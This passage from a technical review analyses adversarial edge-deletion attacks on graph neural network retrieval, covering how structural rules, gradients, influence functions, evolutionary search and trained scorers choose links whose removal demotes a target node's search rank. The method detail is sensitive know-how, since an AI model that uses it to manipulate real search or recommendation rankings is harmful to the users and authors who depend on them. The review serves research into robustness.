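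$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{shifted parameters}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{changed message paths}}.$$

An evasion attack affects the target's rank only through the changed paths, while a poisoning attack also affects it through the shift in the model's parameters. According to Heo and colleagues, earlier influence estimates for graph networks included only the parameter shift. Such an estimate would be zero for an evasion attack.

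To estimate the shift, they looked for parameters close to the trained ones that fit the edited graph better than the original. Using encoders trained on labelled nodes, they checked their predictions against validation loss and two measures of how information spreads through a graph. They did not test ranks, and a contrastively trained encoder would need its own version of the parameter term.

A derivative can be far off even without retraining. In the three-neighbour example, it predicts similarity changes of −0.17 for $a$, +0.02 for $b$ and +0.13 for $c$, whereas the true changes are −0.38, +0.03 and +0.12. The signs are all correct, but the estimate for $a$ is less than half the true size, so it puts the target fifth after that deletion when the target actually falls to sixth. Link $a$ supplies most of the embedding, so removing it is too large a change for the derivative to estimate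 well. The most damaging links will often have this problem.

Hosseini and colleagues define an edge's sensitivity as the absolute value of this derivative and state that a large value means deletion strongly lowers the similarity. But the absolute value discards the sign, so $c$ gets a sensitivity of 0.13, not far below $a$'s 0.17, even though deleting $c$ lifts the target to second place. Their scorer avoids this error because they train it on measured deletions instead of the derivative.

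### Whether endpoint degrees predict the damage

*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* argues against the shortcut of choosing links by the degree of the node at the other end. It claims, in a theorem titled "Non-Correlation of Structural Metrics and Rank Change", that for a connected graph and a fixed target, no monotonic function $g(d_i,d_j)$ of the two endpoint degrees is proportional to the rank change for every edge. A monotonic function is one that never falls or never rises as the degrees grow.

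The theorem is false as a claim about every connected graph, because the constant function $g=0$ fits every edge when the target leads its rivals by so much that no single deletion changes its rank. For some graphs, however, no such function exists, as the three-neighbour example proves. Let $a$ and $c$ both have degree 3. Their links to the target then have the same endpoint degrees, so $g$ has the same value for both. But deleting the link to $a$ lowers the target by two places, while deleting the link to $c$ raises it by two. No function of the degrees, monotonic or not, can be proportional to both changes.

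This argument extends to PageRank and other structural measures. Suppose the links around the target are symmetric, so that swapping $a$ and $c$ would leave the same graph and the two nodes differ only in their words. Boldi, Furia and Vigna (2022) point out in *Monotonicity in Undirected Networks* that nodes that can be swapped this way always have the same centrality score. An attacker who looks only at the graph's structure therefore can't tell the best of the three links to delete from the worst.

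In its proof, the ECIR paper instead differentiates the similarity with respect to an edge and finds that the result contains powers of $A$. It concludes that degrees can't predict the rank change because they describe only direct connections. But degrees also fail for the three-neighbour encoder, whose single layer uses only direct connections, because they don't capture the neighbours' content or its relation to the query.

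Dependence on longer paths also does not rule out a correlation with degree, since a node with many links tends to lie on many long paths. The proof about degree uses the plain adjacency matrix, so it leaves out degree normalisation. In an actual GCN, that normalisation makes the weight of a neighbour's message depend directly on the neighbour's degree.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect the effect of a deletion to depend on the degrees of the edge's endpoints. Kenlay and colleagues show that the output of a linear GCN with $k$ layers changes by at most $k$ times the size of the change in its normalised matrix. For the version without self-links, they bound that size using the degrees of the deleted edges' endpoints. The output can change only a limited amount when the deletions are between high-degree nodes and spread widely over the graph, but it can change more when they are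 concentrated on one poorly connected node. The bound doesn't cover deletions that isolate a node, and it doesn't determine whether the target moves toward the query or away from it.

*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* also asserts that structural measures "correlate only weakly with adversarial vulnerability", but gives no figure for the correlation. Degree seems to be of some use, since a rule that deletes links to low-degree neighbours beat random deletion in every one-edge comparison that Hosseini and colleagues report. Measuring the correlation would take little extra work, because both research groups already delete links one at a time to produce training data. Either group could sort each target's links by the neighbour's degree and by the damage done, then compare the two orders.

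### When a lower score gives a better rank

In the three-neighbour example, the rivals' scores don't change, so a lower similarity can't improve the target's rank. In real graphs, deleting an edge can change rivals' scores too. Suppose a target with features $(2,0)$ is linked to a rival with features $(1,0)$. The target's only other neighbour has features $(0,3)$, and the rival's has $(0,2)$. With the same additive encoder and the query $(1,0)$, the target scores 0.71 and the rival 0.83.

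Deleting the link between the target and its rival lowers the target's score to 0.55. The rival depended on that link more than the target did, and its score drops to 0.45. If no other node scores between 0.55 and 0.71, the target moves up a place despite its lower score.

With a fixed encoder, deleting one edge in a large graph changes the scores of only a small share of the target's rivals. These rivals may still have a disproportionate effect on the target's rank, because linked papers often cover similar subjects and so compete for the same queries.

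The same distinction between score and rank arose years earlier in research on web search. Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2011), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, studied groups of web pages that arrange their outgoing links to raise another page's PageRank. The arrangement that adds most to the page's score need not give it the best rank, since it might raise a competitor even more. They proved that in their setting, having every attacker link only to the chosen page is best for both its score and its rank. Any benefit to a competitor then has to pass through the chosen page first, and it weakens with each further step.

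That proof relies on attackers controlling the direction of their links. In an undirected graph, a link carries influence both ways, so the guarantee fails. The clearest case is Katz's index, which scores a node by counting all the paths that end there, giving longer paths less weight. Deleting an edge can only remove paths, so the scores of both its endpoints fall. Boldi and colleagues nevertheless constructed graphs in which adding an edge lowers an endpoint's rank, so deleting that edge raises it. In one, a hub with 2,756 neighbours of its own has a link into a tightly connected group. When long paths carry enough weight, deleting that link lowers the hub's score but moves it above 54 members of the group, whose scores fall further because they reached the hub's many neighbours through it. When long paths carry little weight, the ranking follows degree and this can't happen.

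PageRank is even less predictable, because deleting an edge in an undirected graph can raise an endpoint's score as well as its rank. Boldi and colleagues looked for the reverse, new edges that hurt an endpoint, in a network of about two million film actors linked by appearing in the same film. About 4% of the new links they tried hurt one of the two actors. For example, a link between Meryl Streep and the much less connected Yasuhiro Tsushima would raise Streep's score and lower Tsushima's. They selected some of the pairs by looking for such effects and call the evidence anecdotal, so the 4% isn't an estimate of how common the effect is.

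Earlier work found no edge whose addition hurt both endpoints, but left open whether one could exist. *Semi-Monotonicity for Spectral Centrality Measures* (Boldi, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) settles the question for PageRank, Katz's index and eigenvector centrality, another score based on paths. In a connected graph, adding an edge always leaves at least one endpoint ahead of every third node that it already matched or beat. It follows that deleting an edge can't promote both endpoints if the graph stays connected. One endpoint can still rise, though, and it may be the node the attacker wants to demote.

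Similarity search lacks even this guarantee. For example, suppose two linked papers both have features $(0,1)$, and each has one other neighbour with features $(3,0)$. For the query $(1,0)$, both papers score 0.83, and deleting the link between them raises both scores to 0.95. Every path counts in a node's favour in centrality, but a path in a search system can bring in content that makes the match worse.

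## Choosing edges by structural rules, gradients or search

Removing an edge can raise the target's rank as well as lower it, so an attacker needs a way to choose which edges to remove. The methods that need the least computation use only the graph's structure. Others use the encoder's gradients or test whole sets of deletions. Most of the gradient methods date from 2018 to 2023 and were designed to attack classification or link prediction, so their published results are weak evidence about their effect on ranking.

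### Rules that use only the links

Random deletion is the baseline for the other methods. The attacker picks $B$ of the target's links uniformly at random, which requires only a list of those links and almost no computation. In the earlier example of a target with neighbours $a=(4,0)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,2)$, one random deletion *improves* the target's rank by a third of a place on average, because only deleting $a$ lowers its rank. A method can therefore do better than random deletion without demoting the target.

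If a target has no more links than the budget, every rule that uses the full budget deletes all of them and has the same effect as random deletion. This will happen often with $B=5$ on Cora, where the average paper has about four links, so comparisons between rules are more informative at $B=1$.

A second rule deletes the links to the neighbours with the fewest links of their own. The GCN's normalisation gives these neighbours the most weight, so losing them should change the embedding more. The attacker needs only the neighbours' degrees, which anyone can count in a public graph.

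Consistent with this reasoning, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* that edges between high-degree nodes in the CiteSeer citation graph had less influence on a linear GCN's validation loss than other edges did. But a large change in the embedding can also raise the target's rank. Suppose $c$'s only link is to the target, while $a$ and $b$ have three links each. The rule then deletes the edge to $c$. In a one-layer GCN, this raises the target's similarity to the query from 0.78 to 0.94 and moves the target from fourth place to second. The rule also has no justification against an averaging GraphSAGE encoder, because each layer weights all of a node's neighbours equally.

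PageRank looks further than the neighbours' degrees. It models a reader who follows links at random and occasionally jumps to a random node, and a node's score is the share of time the reader spends there. In personalized PageRank, every jump returns to one chosen node, here the target. The scores $\pi$ satisfy

$$\pi=(1-\alpha)\,e_t+\alpha\,P^{\top}\pi,\qquad P=D^{-1}A,$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of following a link, $e_t$ is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, and $P$ holds the probabilities of moving from each node to its neighbours. The attacker computes $\pi$ by passing repeatedly over the graph's edges, then deletes the links to the highest-scoring neighbours. The idea has some appeal because message passing resembles a random walk. If the encoder only averages neighbours, a node's weight in the target's embedding is the probability that a walk from the target ends at that node.

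The PageRank and low-degree rules can delete links in opposite orders. The target passes an equal share of its score to each neighbour. A neighbour with no other links receives only that share, while better-connected neighbours also receive score from their other links. The low-degree rule therefore deletes the link to the neighbour with no other links first, and the PageRank rule deletes it last.

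The last rule needs a link predictor, a model that estimates how likely any two nodes are to be linked. The attacker trains it once on the graph and deletes the target's least likely links. Such deletions may be hard to notice, but they may not demote the target. Unlikely links tend to lead to nodes unlike the target, so losing them can move its embedding back toward its own subject. If the predictor scores links by the dot product of the two nodes' features, $a$ scores 4 in the example while $b$ and $c$ score 2. The rule then starts with $b$ or $c$, and either deletion promotes the target. The rule would work better on a computing paper that appears in biology searches only because of one unusual link to a biology paper.

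None of these rules uses the query, so each deletes the same links whether the attacker wants to hide the target from biology searches or computing searches.

### Following a gradient

Gradients can take the query into account. As in the derivative estimate described earlier, the attacker relaxes the graph by letting the adjacency entry $A_{ij}$ take any value between 0 and 1, where a link of weight 0.5 passes on half a message. The similarity $s$ after a deletion is then roughly

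$$s(A\text{ without edge }ij)\;\approx\;s(A)-\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

The two entries for an undirected edge in the adjacency matrix change together. The attacker deletes the edge with the largest positive derivative. One backward pass through the encoder computes the derivatives for all edges at once, but it requires the encoder's weights or a substitute encoder.

This estimate is often poor for the most important links, and projected gradient descent improves on it by taking many small steps. After each step, it recomputes the derivatives and moves any weight outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit. In the three-neighbour example, only $a$'s weight falls at first, because weakening $b$ or $c$ would raise the similarity. Once $a$'s weight drops below 0.5, the derivative for $b$ changes sign and $b$'s weight starts to fall too. The descent ends with $a$ and $b$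 at 0 and $c$ at 1. Deleting $a$ and $b$ is the best attack, and because $c$ ends at 1, an attacker allowed a third deletion should not use it.

Rank itself gives gradient descent nothing to follow. It stays constant while the target's score moves between two rivals and jumps when the score passes one, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker could use a smooth substitute,

$$\tilde r(t)=1+\sum_{v\in C\setminus\{t\}}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_v-s_t)/\tau}},$$

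which approaches the true rank as $\tau$ shrinks. This would also account for deletions that change the rivals' scores $s_v$. The older attacks optimise other quantities.

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) came closest to the ranking problem in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*. One of their attacks raises or lowers the similarity of a chosen pair of nodes. If the query is a node, lowering its similarity to the target is most of what a demotion attack requires. They attacked DeepWalk and LINE, which learn node vectors from the links alone. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and treats them as sentences, with nodes as words.

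Because these vectors come out of training, the gradient has to account for retraining. Sun and colleagues relied on an earlier result that both methods approximately factorise a matrix $Z$, computed from the graph, into node vectors $X_i$ and context vectors $Y_j$. At the optimum,

$$\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial Z_{ij}}=\Bigl(\sum_{j'\in\Omega_i}Y_{j'}Y_{j'}^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}Y_j,$$

where $\Omega_i$ lists the nonzero entries in row $i$ of $Z$. The chain rule then links each adjacency entry to the pair's similarity. The derivation holds the node degrees constant, so it leaves out the reweighting of surviving links. After the descent, the attacker deletes the existing links with weights closest to 0. A version for additions picks the missing links with weights closest to 1.

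In a network of 1,000 co-authors from machine learning and security, deleting five edges lowered the similarity of John Mitchell and Trevor Hastie from 0.67 to 0.37. None of the five edges was connected to either man, and the top two lay on the shortest path between them. This is only one pair, but it suggests that an attacker who considers only incident edges may miss effective deletions.

A second attack was designed to lower the average precision of link prediction across the whole graph. Average precision measures how well a method ranks real links above false ones, and its maximum is 1. The results below are for 300 deletions on Cora.

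| How the attacker chose the links | DeepWalk | LINE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| At random | 0.913 | 0.886 |
| Largest sum of endpoint degrees | 0.916 | 0.888 |
| On the most shortest paths | 0.924 | 0.889 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.861 |

The two structural rules did no better than random deletion, and cutting the links that lie on the most shortest paths even left DeepWalk slightly more accurate than before. The gradient attack was the most effective, except at small budgets. Against LINE, it did less damage than random deletion at 25, 50 and 100 links. With 25 deletions, average precision was 0.915 under the gradient attack and 0.901 under random deletion. Gradient attacks may therefore be a poor choice when only a handful of links can be removed, although this one aimed to reduce accuracy across the whole graph rather than the rank of one node.

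Adding links did far more damage than removing them, and 300 added links lowered DeepWalk's average precision to 0.503. However, *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) reported that removing links had the stronger effect in its link-prediction test.

### Scoring whole flips

Bojchevski and Günnemann also attacked DeepWalk, but they argued that a gradient is of limited use because it describes a tiny change while an attacker makes a full one. They estimated the effect of each complete flip, meaning the deletion of an existing link or the addition of a missing one. DeepWalk's loss depends approximately on the eigenvalues $\lambda_y$ that solve $Au_y=\lambda_yDu_y$. When the attacker deletes the link between $i$ and $j$, each eigenvalue changes by about

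$$\Delta\lambda_y=-\bigl(2u_{yi}u_{yj}-\lambda_y(u_{yi}^2+u_{yj}^2)\bigr),$$

where $u_{yi}$ is the entry of the eigenvector $u_y$ for node $i$. Once the attacker has the eigenvectors, each eigenvalue's update takes constant time.

Across 20,000 candidate flips on Cora, the estimated loss had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss for the eigenvalue method and 0.11 for a gradient-based one. The version of Cora used has only about 8,000 links, so most of the candidates must have been additions, and the gap may be different for deletions.

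They also looked for a simple pattern in the 1,000 flips their method ranked highest. Nodes of low, medium and high degree all appeared among the endpoints, and edge centrality didn't separate the chosen edges from the rest. Chen and colleagues found that edges between high-degree nodes matter less. Despite this apparent conflict, the low-degree rule could still help against a GCN, because DeepWalk doesn't use GCN layers and the two papers measured different losses.

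To get a single node misclassified, Bojchevski and Günnemann considered only edge flips (additions or deletions) that touch the target, after initial tests showed that these did much more damage. They estimated the target's new embedding after each flip, passed it to a classifier, and scored the flip by the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class. They chose the flips with the lowest scores. With a budget of the target's degree plus three, the attack caused 77.89% of nodes to be misclassified on average, against 33.64% for random flips. Because the budget allows additions, these results are weak evidence of what deletions achieve alone.

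Their targeted attack on link prediction is easier to adapt to ranking. It estimates the embeddings after each edge flip and computes average precision directly from them, so it doesn't need to differentiate that metric. An attacker could use the same embeddings to compute the target's rank instead.

Nettack, from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, scores flips in a similar way for node classification. It replaces the GCN with a linear version, derives a formula for how each flip changes the class probabilities, and greedily picks the best-scoring flips. It can add or delete edges and change node features. To demote a node, an attacker could replace the class probabilities with the cosine similarity between the node's linear embedding and the query. The scores would still be wrong wherever the real encoder's nonlinear functions matter.

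*VIKING* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2021) later added supervision to this kind of poisoning. Gupta and Chakraborty measured the damage on node classification and link prediction, neither of which measures rank, and reported that it exceeded the damage from earlier poisoning methods by up to 18%. A semi-supervised version did about as well.

Many of these methods need a lot of memory on large graphs. An attack that treats every possible link as a continuous variable must store a number for each pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. For PubMed, that is about 389 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each, before the program stores anything for the backward pass. Memory use also grows quadratically for NAG-R, a gradient attack from 2023. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) attributed the problem to using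 the whole graph and built an attack on node classification that needs only a much smaller subgraph.

In principle, deletion avoids most of this computation and memory use. PubMed has 44,338 links, so an attacker who only deletes links needs 44,338 derivatives instead of 389 million. If the attacker can delete only the target's links, only a few are needed. Existing programs don't necessarily achieve this saving. When Chen and colleagues limited MetaAttack, a gradient attack on a GCN's training, to deletions, it still ran out of memory on PubMed with a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

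### Scoring edges for the whole graph

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if some of its training data were missing. Chen and colleagues extended them to deleted edges, using a linear GCN. Their method first calculates exactly how the deletion changes each node's representation, from $z_k$ to $z_k+\delta_k$. It then estimates how retraining would shift the model's parameters:

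$$\mathcal I(-e_{ij})=-H^{-1}\sum_{k\in V_{\text{train}}}\bigl(\nabla\ell(z_k+\delta_k,y_k)-\nabla\ell(z_k,y_k)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $y_k$ is the label of node $k$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula treats the deletion as replacing the old training examples with slightly different ones. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ converts the resulting change in the gradient into a change in parameters.

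Chen and colleagues checked these estimates by deleting edges or nodes and retraining, and found rank correlations of 0.847 to 0.981 between estimated and actual influence. They also proved a bound on the error. The bound grows as the deletion changes the representations more and as regularisation (the penalty on large parameters) gets weaker. The estimates are therefore least certain for the deletions that change the representations most, which are often the ones an attacker wants.

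To attack a GCN, they used the linear model as a stand-in to estimate how much deleting each edge would lower accuracy, then deleted the edges with the largest estimated drops. Deleting 5% of Cora's edges lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 72.8%, compared with 73.3% under MetaAttack. The gap was larger when 1% of edges were deleted, with accuracy at 77.3%, compared with 79.6% under MetaAttack. On PubMed, deleting 1% of edges lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 69.3%. A small share of edges accounted for much of the effect.

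This method only deletes edges, which fits the demotion problem, but it needs class labels and is designed to affect overall accuracy. If the encoder stays fixed, the attacker needs only the change $\delta_t$ in the target's representation.

Spectral Edge Attacks (SEA), from December 2025, also gives each edge one score for the whole graph. Its Spade scores measure how robust the model is around each edge. The attack deletes the edges with the lowest scores, which are the most robust, and a second variant adds edges. SEA is a white-box attack on node classification, tested on CiteSeer with a fixed GCN and compared with random deletion. *T2T-LA* (Wang, 2025), which seems to be the second version of the same paper, replaces the attack with an unrelated method in which a language model designs graphs for clustering.

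*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) uses the same scores defensively, deleting the *highest*-scoring edges before an attack. Removing 20% of CiteSeer's edges this way lowered accuracy on the unattacked graph from 68.4% to 66.2%, so losing these edges does some harm too. For a demotion attack, the larger problem is that the scores don't depend on the query, so an attacker can't use them to tell whether a link raises or lowers the target's rank in a biology search.

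### When finding the best set is hard

Even an attacker who knows the exact outcome of every deletion still has to choose which set of links to delete. *Attacking Similarity-Based Link Prediction in Social Networks* (2018) studied the related problem of deleting links to lower the similarity of certain pairs of nodes. Its similarity scores are computed from the links alone, without features or a neural network.

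The paper proves that finding the best deletions is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. The result covers several local scores, which depend on the neighbours two nodes share, and two global ones, Katz similarity and average commute time. Katz similarity applies the path counting of Katz's index to a pair of nodes. Average commute time is the expected length of a random walk from one node to the other and back, which the attacker tries to increase.

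For a single pair of nodes, the paper finds the optimal deletions for all its local scores. For a group of nodes, it does so for one class of local scores, which includes resource allocation. Finding the optimal deletions for Katz similarity or commute time is NP-hard even for a single pair.

The best edges to remove can be easy to find when the attack targets the score of a single pair of nodes. The resource allocation index, for example, scores a pair by summing $1/d_w$ over their shared neighbours $w$, where $d_w$ is the number of links $w$ has. Deleting the link between one of the pair and a shared neighbour removes that neighbour's term from the sum. The low-degree rule, applied to shared neighbours, is therefore optimal, because the neighbours with the fewest links contribute the largest terms.

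Embedding similarity has more in common with the Katz score. If each node had a single feature of its own, the dot product of two nodes' embeddings from a $k$-layer linear encoder would count the paths of length $2k$ between them. There is no general reason to expect an easy solution to demoting a node, although this resemblance doesn't prove that the problem is NP-hard, because retrieval uses real features, cosine similarity and ranks.

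For the hard local cases, the paper minimises an upper bound on the scores. This turns the task into maximising a submodular function, in which each further deletion adds less than it would have added earlier, and greedy selection suits such functions. Demotion is not submodular, because in the three-neighbour example deleting $b$ helps the attacker only after $a$ has been deleted.

Greedy selection can miss the best set even when the attacker retests every link after each deletion. For example, a target might have features $(1,14)$ and neighbours $(4,0)$, $(5,2)$ and $(5,2)$, with the additive encoder and the query $(1,0)$. Greedy selection deletes $(4,0)$ first, and the best second deletion then lowers the similarity to 0.351. Deleting both $(5,2)$ neighbours instead would lower it to 0.336. The difference is small, but it could change the target's rank if a rival's score lies between those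 two values.

### Searching with trials

When the budget is small, an attacker can sometimes test every possible set of deletions. A target with four links has only 16 such sets, including the empty one. A target with 31 links, the average in Amazon-Photo, has 206,368 sets of up to five deletions, while greedy selection with retesting needs at most 145 trials. If the attacker can delete any edge in Cora, there are about $4\times10^{16}$ sets of five, far too many to test.

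Evolutionary search is meant for spaces of that size. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) describes an early version that keeps a population of altered graphs and scores each by the loss of the model under attack. It randomly changes candidates by moving one end of an edited edge to a different node. Each score requires running the model, which takes compute proportional to the number of nodes and edges.

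*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) revived the approach. Each candidate is a short list of edges to add or delete. The search starts from random lists, keeps the ones that most reduce the model's accuracy, and combines them into new lists. A list needs one number per changed edge instead of one per pair of nodes, so its length depends on the budget and not on the size of the graph. On average, *EvA* reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack.

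The paper compares its method with PRBCD, a gradient attack that uses a different loss. Its hypothesis is that the gradient attack gets stuck at solutions that no small change improves, while evolutionary search explores more widely.

EvA needs no gradient and accepts any objective, so it could optimise rank directly. The attacker would restrict EvA's lists of edge changes to deletions and keep those that rank the target lowest. Many deletion sets leave the rank unchanged, so it would help to break ties using the target's similarity.

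The method is black-box because it needs only the model's outputs, but it requires too many queries to be practical against a live system. With a private copy of the encoder, the trials for one target take little compute, but they add up over many targets. At 145 trials per target, greedy selection for 1,000 targets in Amazon-Photo would take 145,000 runs, because the results for one target wouldn't reduce the work for the next.

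## Choosing edges with a model trained on trial deletions

In the two 2026 papers, the attacker runs many trial deletions for some targets and trains a model on the results, to try to avoid running new trials for every target. In each trial, the attacker deletes one edge, measures the effect on the target and restores the edge. The model learns to predict this effect from a numerical description of the edge, and the attacker then deletes the edges with the highest predictions.

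### The edge impact estimator

The model in *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, the edge impact estimator, learns from changes in rank. The label $s(e)$ for a link $e$ is the rank demotion from deleting that link alone, so it is negative if the deletion promotes the target. The model's input describes the link's two endpoints, $i$ and $j$:

$$h_e=\bigl[\,\mathrm{AGG}(z_i,z_j)\;\|\;d_i,\,d_j\,\bigr].$$

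AGG combines the two embeddings into one vector, and the bars append the two optional degrees to it. The estimator is a multilayer perceptron, a small and simple neural network, which turns the resulting vector into a single score.

Khosrojerdi and colleagues don't specify which function AGG is, although that determines what the estimator can learn. If AGG takes the average, endpoint embeddings of $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ give $(1,1)$, as do two embeddings of $(1,1)$. The estimator then can't distinguish a link between two unrelated papers from a link between two near-identical ones. Concatenating the embeddings would preserve the difference.

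The input also leaves out the query, although the label depends on it. In the earlier example with neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$, deleting $a$ does the most damage for the query $(1,0)$ and deleting $c$ does the least, while the order is reversed for the query $(0,1)$. Each link has the same features for both queries, so an estimator trained equally on both would do best by giving all three links the same score. The estimator can still work if each target is always paired with the same kind of query, such as searches for the target's own subject, because the target's embedding then carries some information about the query.

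The paper first presents training as a matter of minimising the squared error $(f_\theta(h_e)-s(e))^2$, where $f_\theta$ is the estimator. That would be a poor fit for rank changes, which can be very large for a few links. Being wrong by 500 places on one link would count as much as being wrong by five places on 10,000 links. The loss that the paper then adopts uses only the order of the labels. With a hat marking predicted scores, it is

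$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{(e,e')\in P_t}\log\!\left(1+e^{-(\hat s_e-\hat s_{e'})}\right),\qquad P_t=\{(e,e'):s(e)>s(e')\},$$

where $T$ is the set of training targets and $P_t$ contains every pair of the target's links in which the first did more damage than the second. The loss for a pair is small when the estimator scores the more damaging link well above the other.

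In the three-neighbour example, the measured rank changes are 2 for $a$, −1 for $b$ and −2 for $c$. If the estimator predicts 0.5, 0.8 and −0.2, it puts $a$ and $b$ in the wrong order. That pair contributes 0.85 to the sum, while the two correctly ordered pairs contribute 0.40 and 0.31. The next training step raises $a$'s score and lowers the other two. It lowers $c$'s score about twice as much as $b$'s, because the pair of $b$ and $c$ partly offsets the decrease in $b$'s score.

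Dividing by $|P_t|$ gives each target the same weight, so a target with hundreds of links doesn't dominate training. Targets with a single link have no pairs, so they contribute nothing. A pair of links also contributes nothing if deleting either one changes the rank by the same amount, which will be common where few rivals have scores near the target's.

Khosrojerdi and colleagues call this listwise learning to rank, but their loss compares two links at a time, whereas a listwise loss compares the predicted and measured lists as wholes. They use the loss as a substitute for normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure of ranking quality that can't be differentiated. NDCG gives the most credit for getting the top of a list right, while their loss gives equal weight to every pair of links for the same target.

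The difference matters most for targets with many links. An attacker who can delete only one link needs to find the most damaging one, but when a target has 31 links, only 30 of the 465 pairs include that link, compared with half the pairs when a target has four. Weighting each pair by how much NDCG would change if its two links swapped places in the ranking would bring the loss closer to its stated purpose.

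Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that a deletion has no effect, nor does a negative score mean that it helps the target. The attacker can use the scores to rank the links but not to decide when to stop deleting them. If the model had been trained with squared error, it would have predicted how many rank places the target loses with each deletion, and the attacker could have stopped at the first negative prediction.

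The attacker scores each of the target's edges and deletes the $B$ with the highest scores. Khosrojerdi and colleagues give the complexity as $O(|E_t|)$, where $E_t$ is the set of the target's edges, and compare it with $O(|E||V|)$ for exhaustive search. But exhaustive search tests every edge in the graph, and testing only the target's edges directly would also take $|E_t|$ trials. For each edge, the estimator saves time by running a small network once instead of re-encoding the target. The comparison also leaves out the trial deletions needed to train the estimator.

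### The ego-network scorer

Hosseini and colleagues assume that a link's importance depends on its surroundings. Their model, the ego-network scorer, takes as input several random samples of the target's neighbourhood, which they call ego networks.

The method builds a view by starting at the target and moving outward one step at a time, sampling up to $s_h$ neighbours at step $h$. If the view exceeds its maximum size $S_{\max}$, the method keeps the target and its immediate neighbours and fills the remaining places by sampling from the other nodes. A node's chance of selection is proportional to its degree raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ all nodes have the same chance, and at $\alpha=1$ a node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to be chosen as a node with one. The method then adds any nodes needed to connect the sample to the target. If the view is then too large,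 the method drops the nodes farthest from the target, removing those with the lowest degree first when distances are equal.

These limits can leave some of the target's own links without a score, because the scorer rates a link only in views that contain it. If each of $m$ views includes $s_1$ of the target's $d_t$ neighbours at random, and neighbours don't re-enter by another route, a given link is missing from all of them with probability

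$$\left(1-\frac{s_1}{d_t}\right)^m.$$

For a target with 31 links, five views of ten neighbours each would miss 14% of the links, or about four. The manuscript doesn't give the sample sizes or the number of views it used, and it doesn't list the features that describe a link within a view.

The label is the fall in the target's average similarity $J$ to its queries, with increases set to zero:

$$\hat S(t,e)=\max\bigl(J(G;t)-J(G\setminus\{e\};t),\,0\bigr).$$

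If there is only one query and the deletion doesn't change any rival's score, a larger fall in similarity never gives the target a better rank, so the two papers' labels order the damaging deletions the same way, apart from ties. Similarity gives finer labels because it changes even when the target's rank stays the same. But it doesn't reflect changes in rivals' scores. The manuscript also calls $J$ a "positive margin" without defining the term. A margin over rival nodes could capture some of the changes in rivals' scores.

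The scorer $f_\theta$ learns to predict the label from the link's features in each view $G_s$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(t,e,G_s)\in\mathcal D}\bigl(f_\theta(h_e(G_s))-\hat S(t,e)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathcal D$ contains every combination of a training target, one of its links and a view in which the link appears. During an attack, the method samples new views and averages a link's scores over the $m_e$ views that contain it:

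$$\tilde S(t,e)=\frac{1}{m_e}\sum_{r:\,e\in G_s^{(r)}}f_\theta\bigl(h_e(G_s^{(r)})\bigr).$$

It then deletes the $B$ links with the highest averages.

The squared error gives more weight to targets with many links, since each link adds training examples. It also rewards the scorer for learning that some targets are more fragile than others, which doesn't help the attacker choose among one target's links. The edge impact estimator's loss avoids this problem because it compares only links of the same target.

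Hosseini and colleagues' abstract on their lab's website mentions defence mechanisms, but their conference submission contains none, so the published paper may differ from the submission in other ways too.

### Where the trial deletions take place

The manuscript gives two accounts of how the labels are produced. In the introduction and the list of contributions, the attacker deletes each candidate link within each sampled view and records the change in that view. In the method section, the attacker deletes each link from the full graph and uses the resulting label for every view that contains the link. The cost analysis fits the second account because it counts one evaluation per link, rather than one per link in each view.

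Under the second account, the method has little to do with context. A link's correct score is the same in every view, so an ideal scorer would ignore the differences between views. Averaging then reduces noise that the sampling itself introduced. This might still help if the encoder also samples neighbours, as GraphSAGE can, but a GCN always uses the complete neighbourhood.

Deleting links inside the views would produce more informative labels. Suppose each view in the three-neighbour example contains two of the target's three neighbours, with each pair equally likely. For each link, the table gives the clipped fall in similarity when the attacker deletes it from the full graph, and the average clipped fall when the attacker deletes it from the views that contain it.

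| Link | Full graph | Inside the views |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.07 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 |

On the full graph, $b$ and $c$ get the same label. In the views, $b$ scores higher because one of its two views lacks $a$, and without $a$ the link to $b$ supports the target's similarity. An attacker with two deletions would then choose $a$ and $b$, the best pair. Unlike labels from the full graph, views with missing neighbours give the scorer some evidence of how deletions interact. This advantage would disappear if every view kept all three neighbours, as might happen for a target with few links.

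### Clipping and risky deletions

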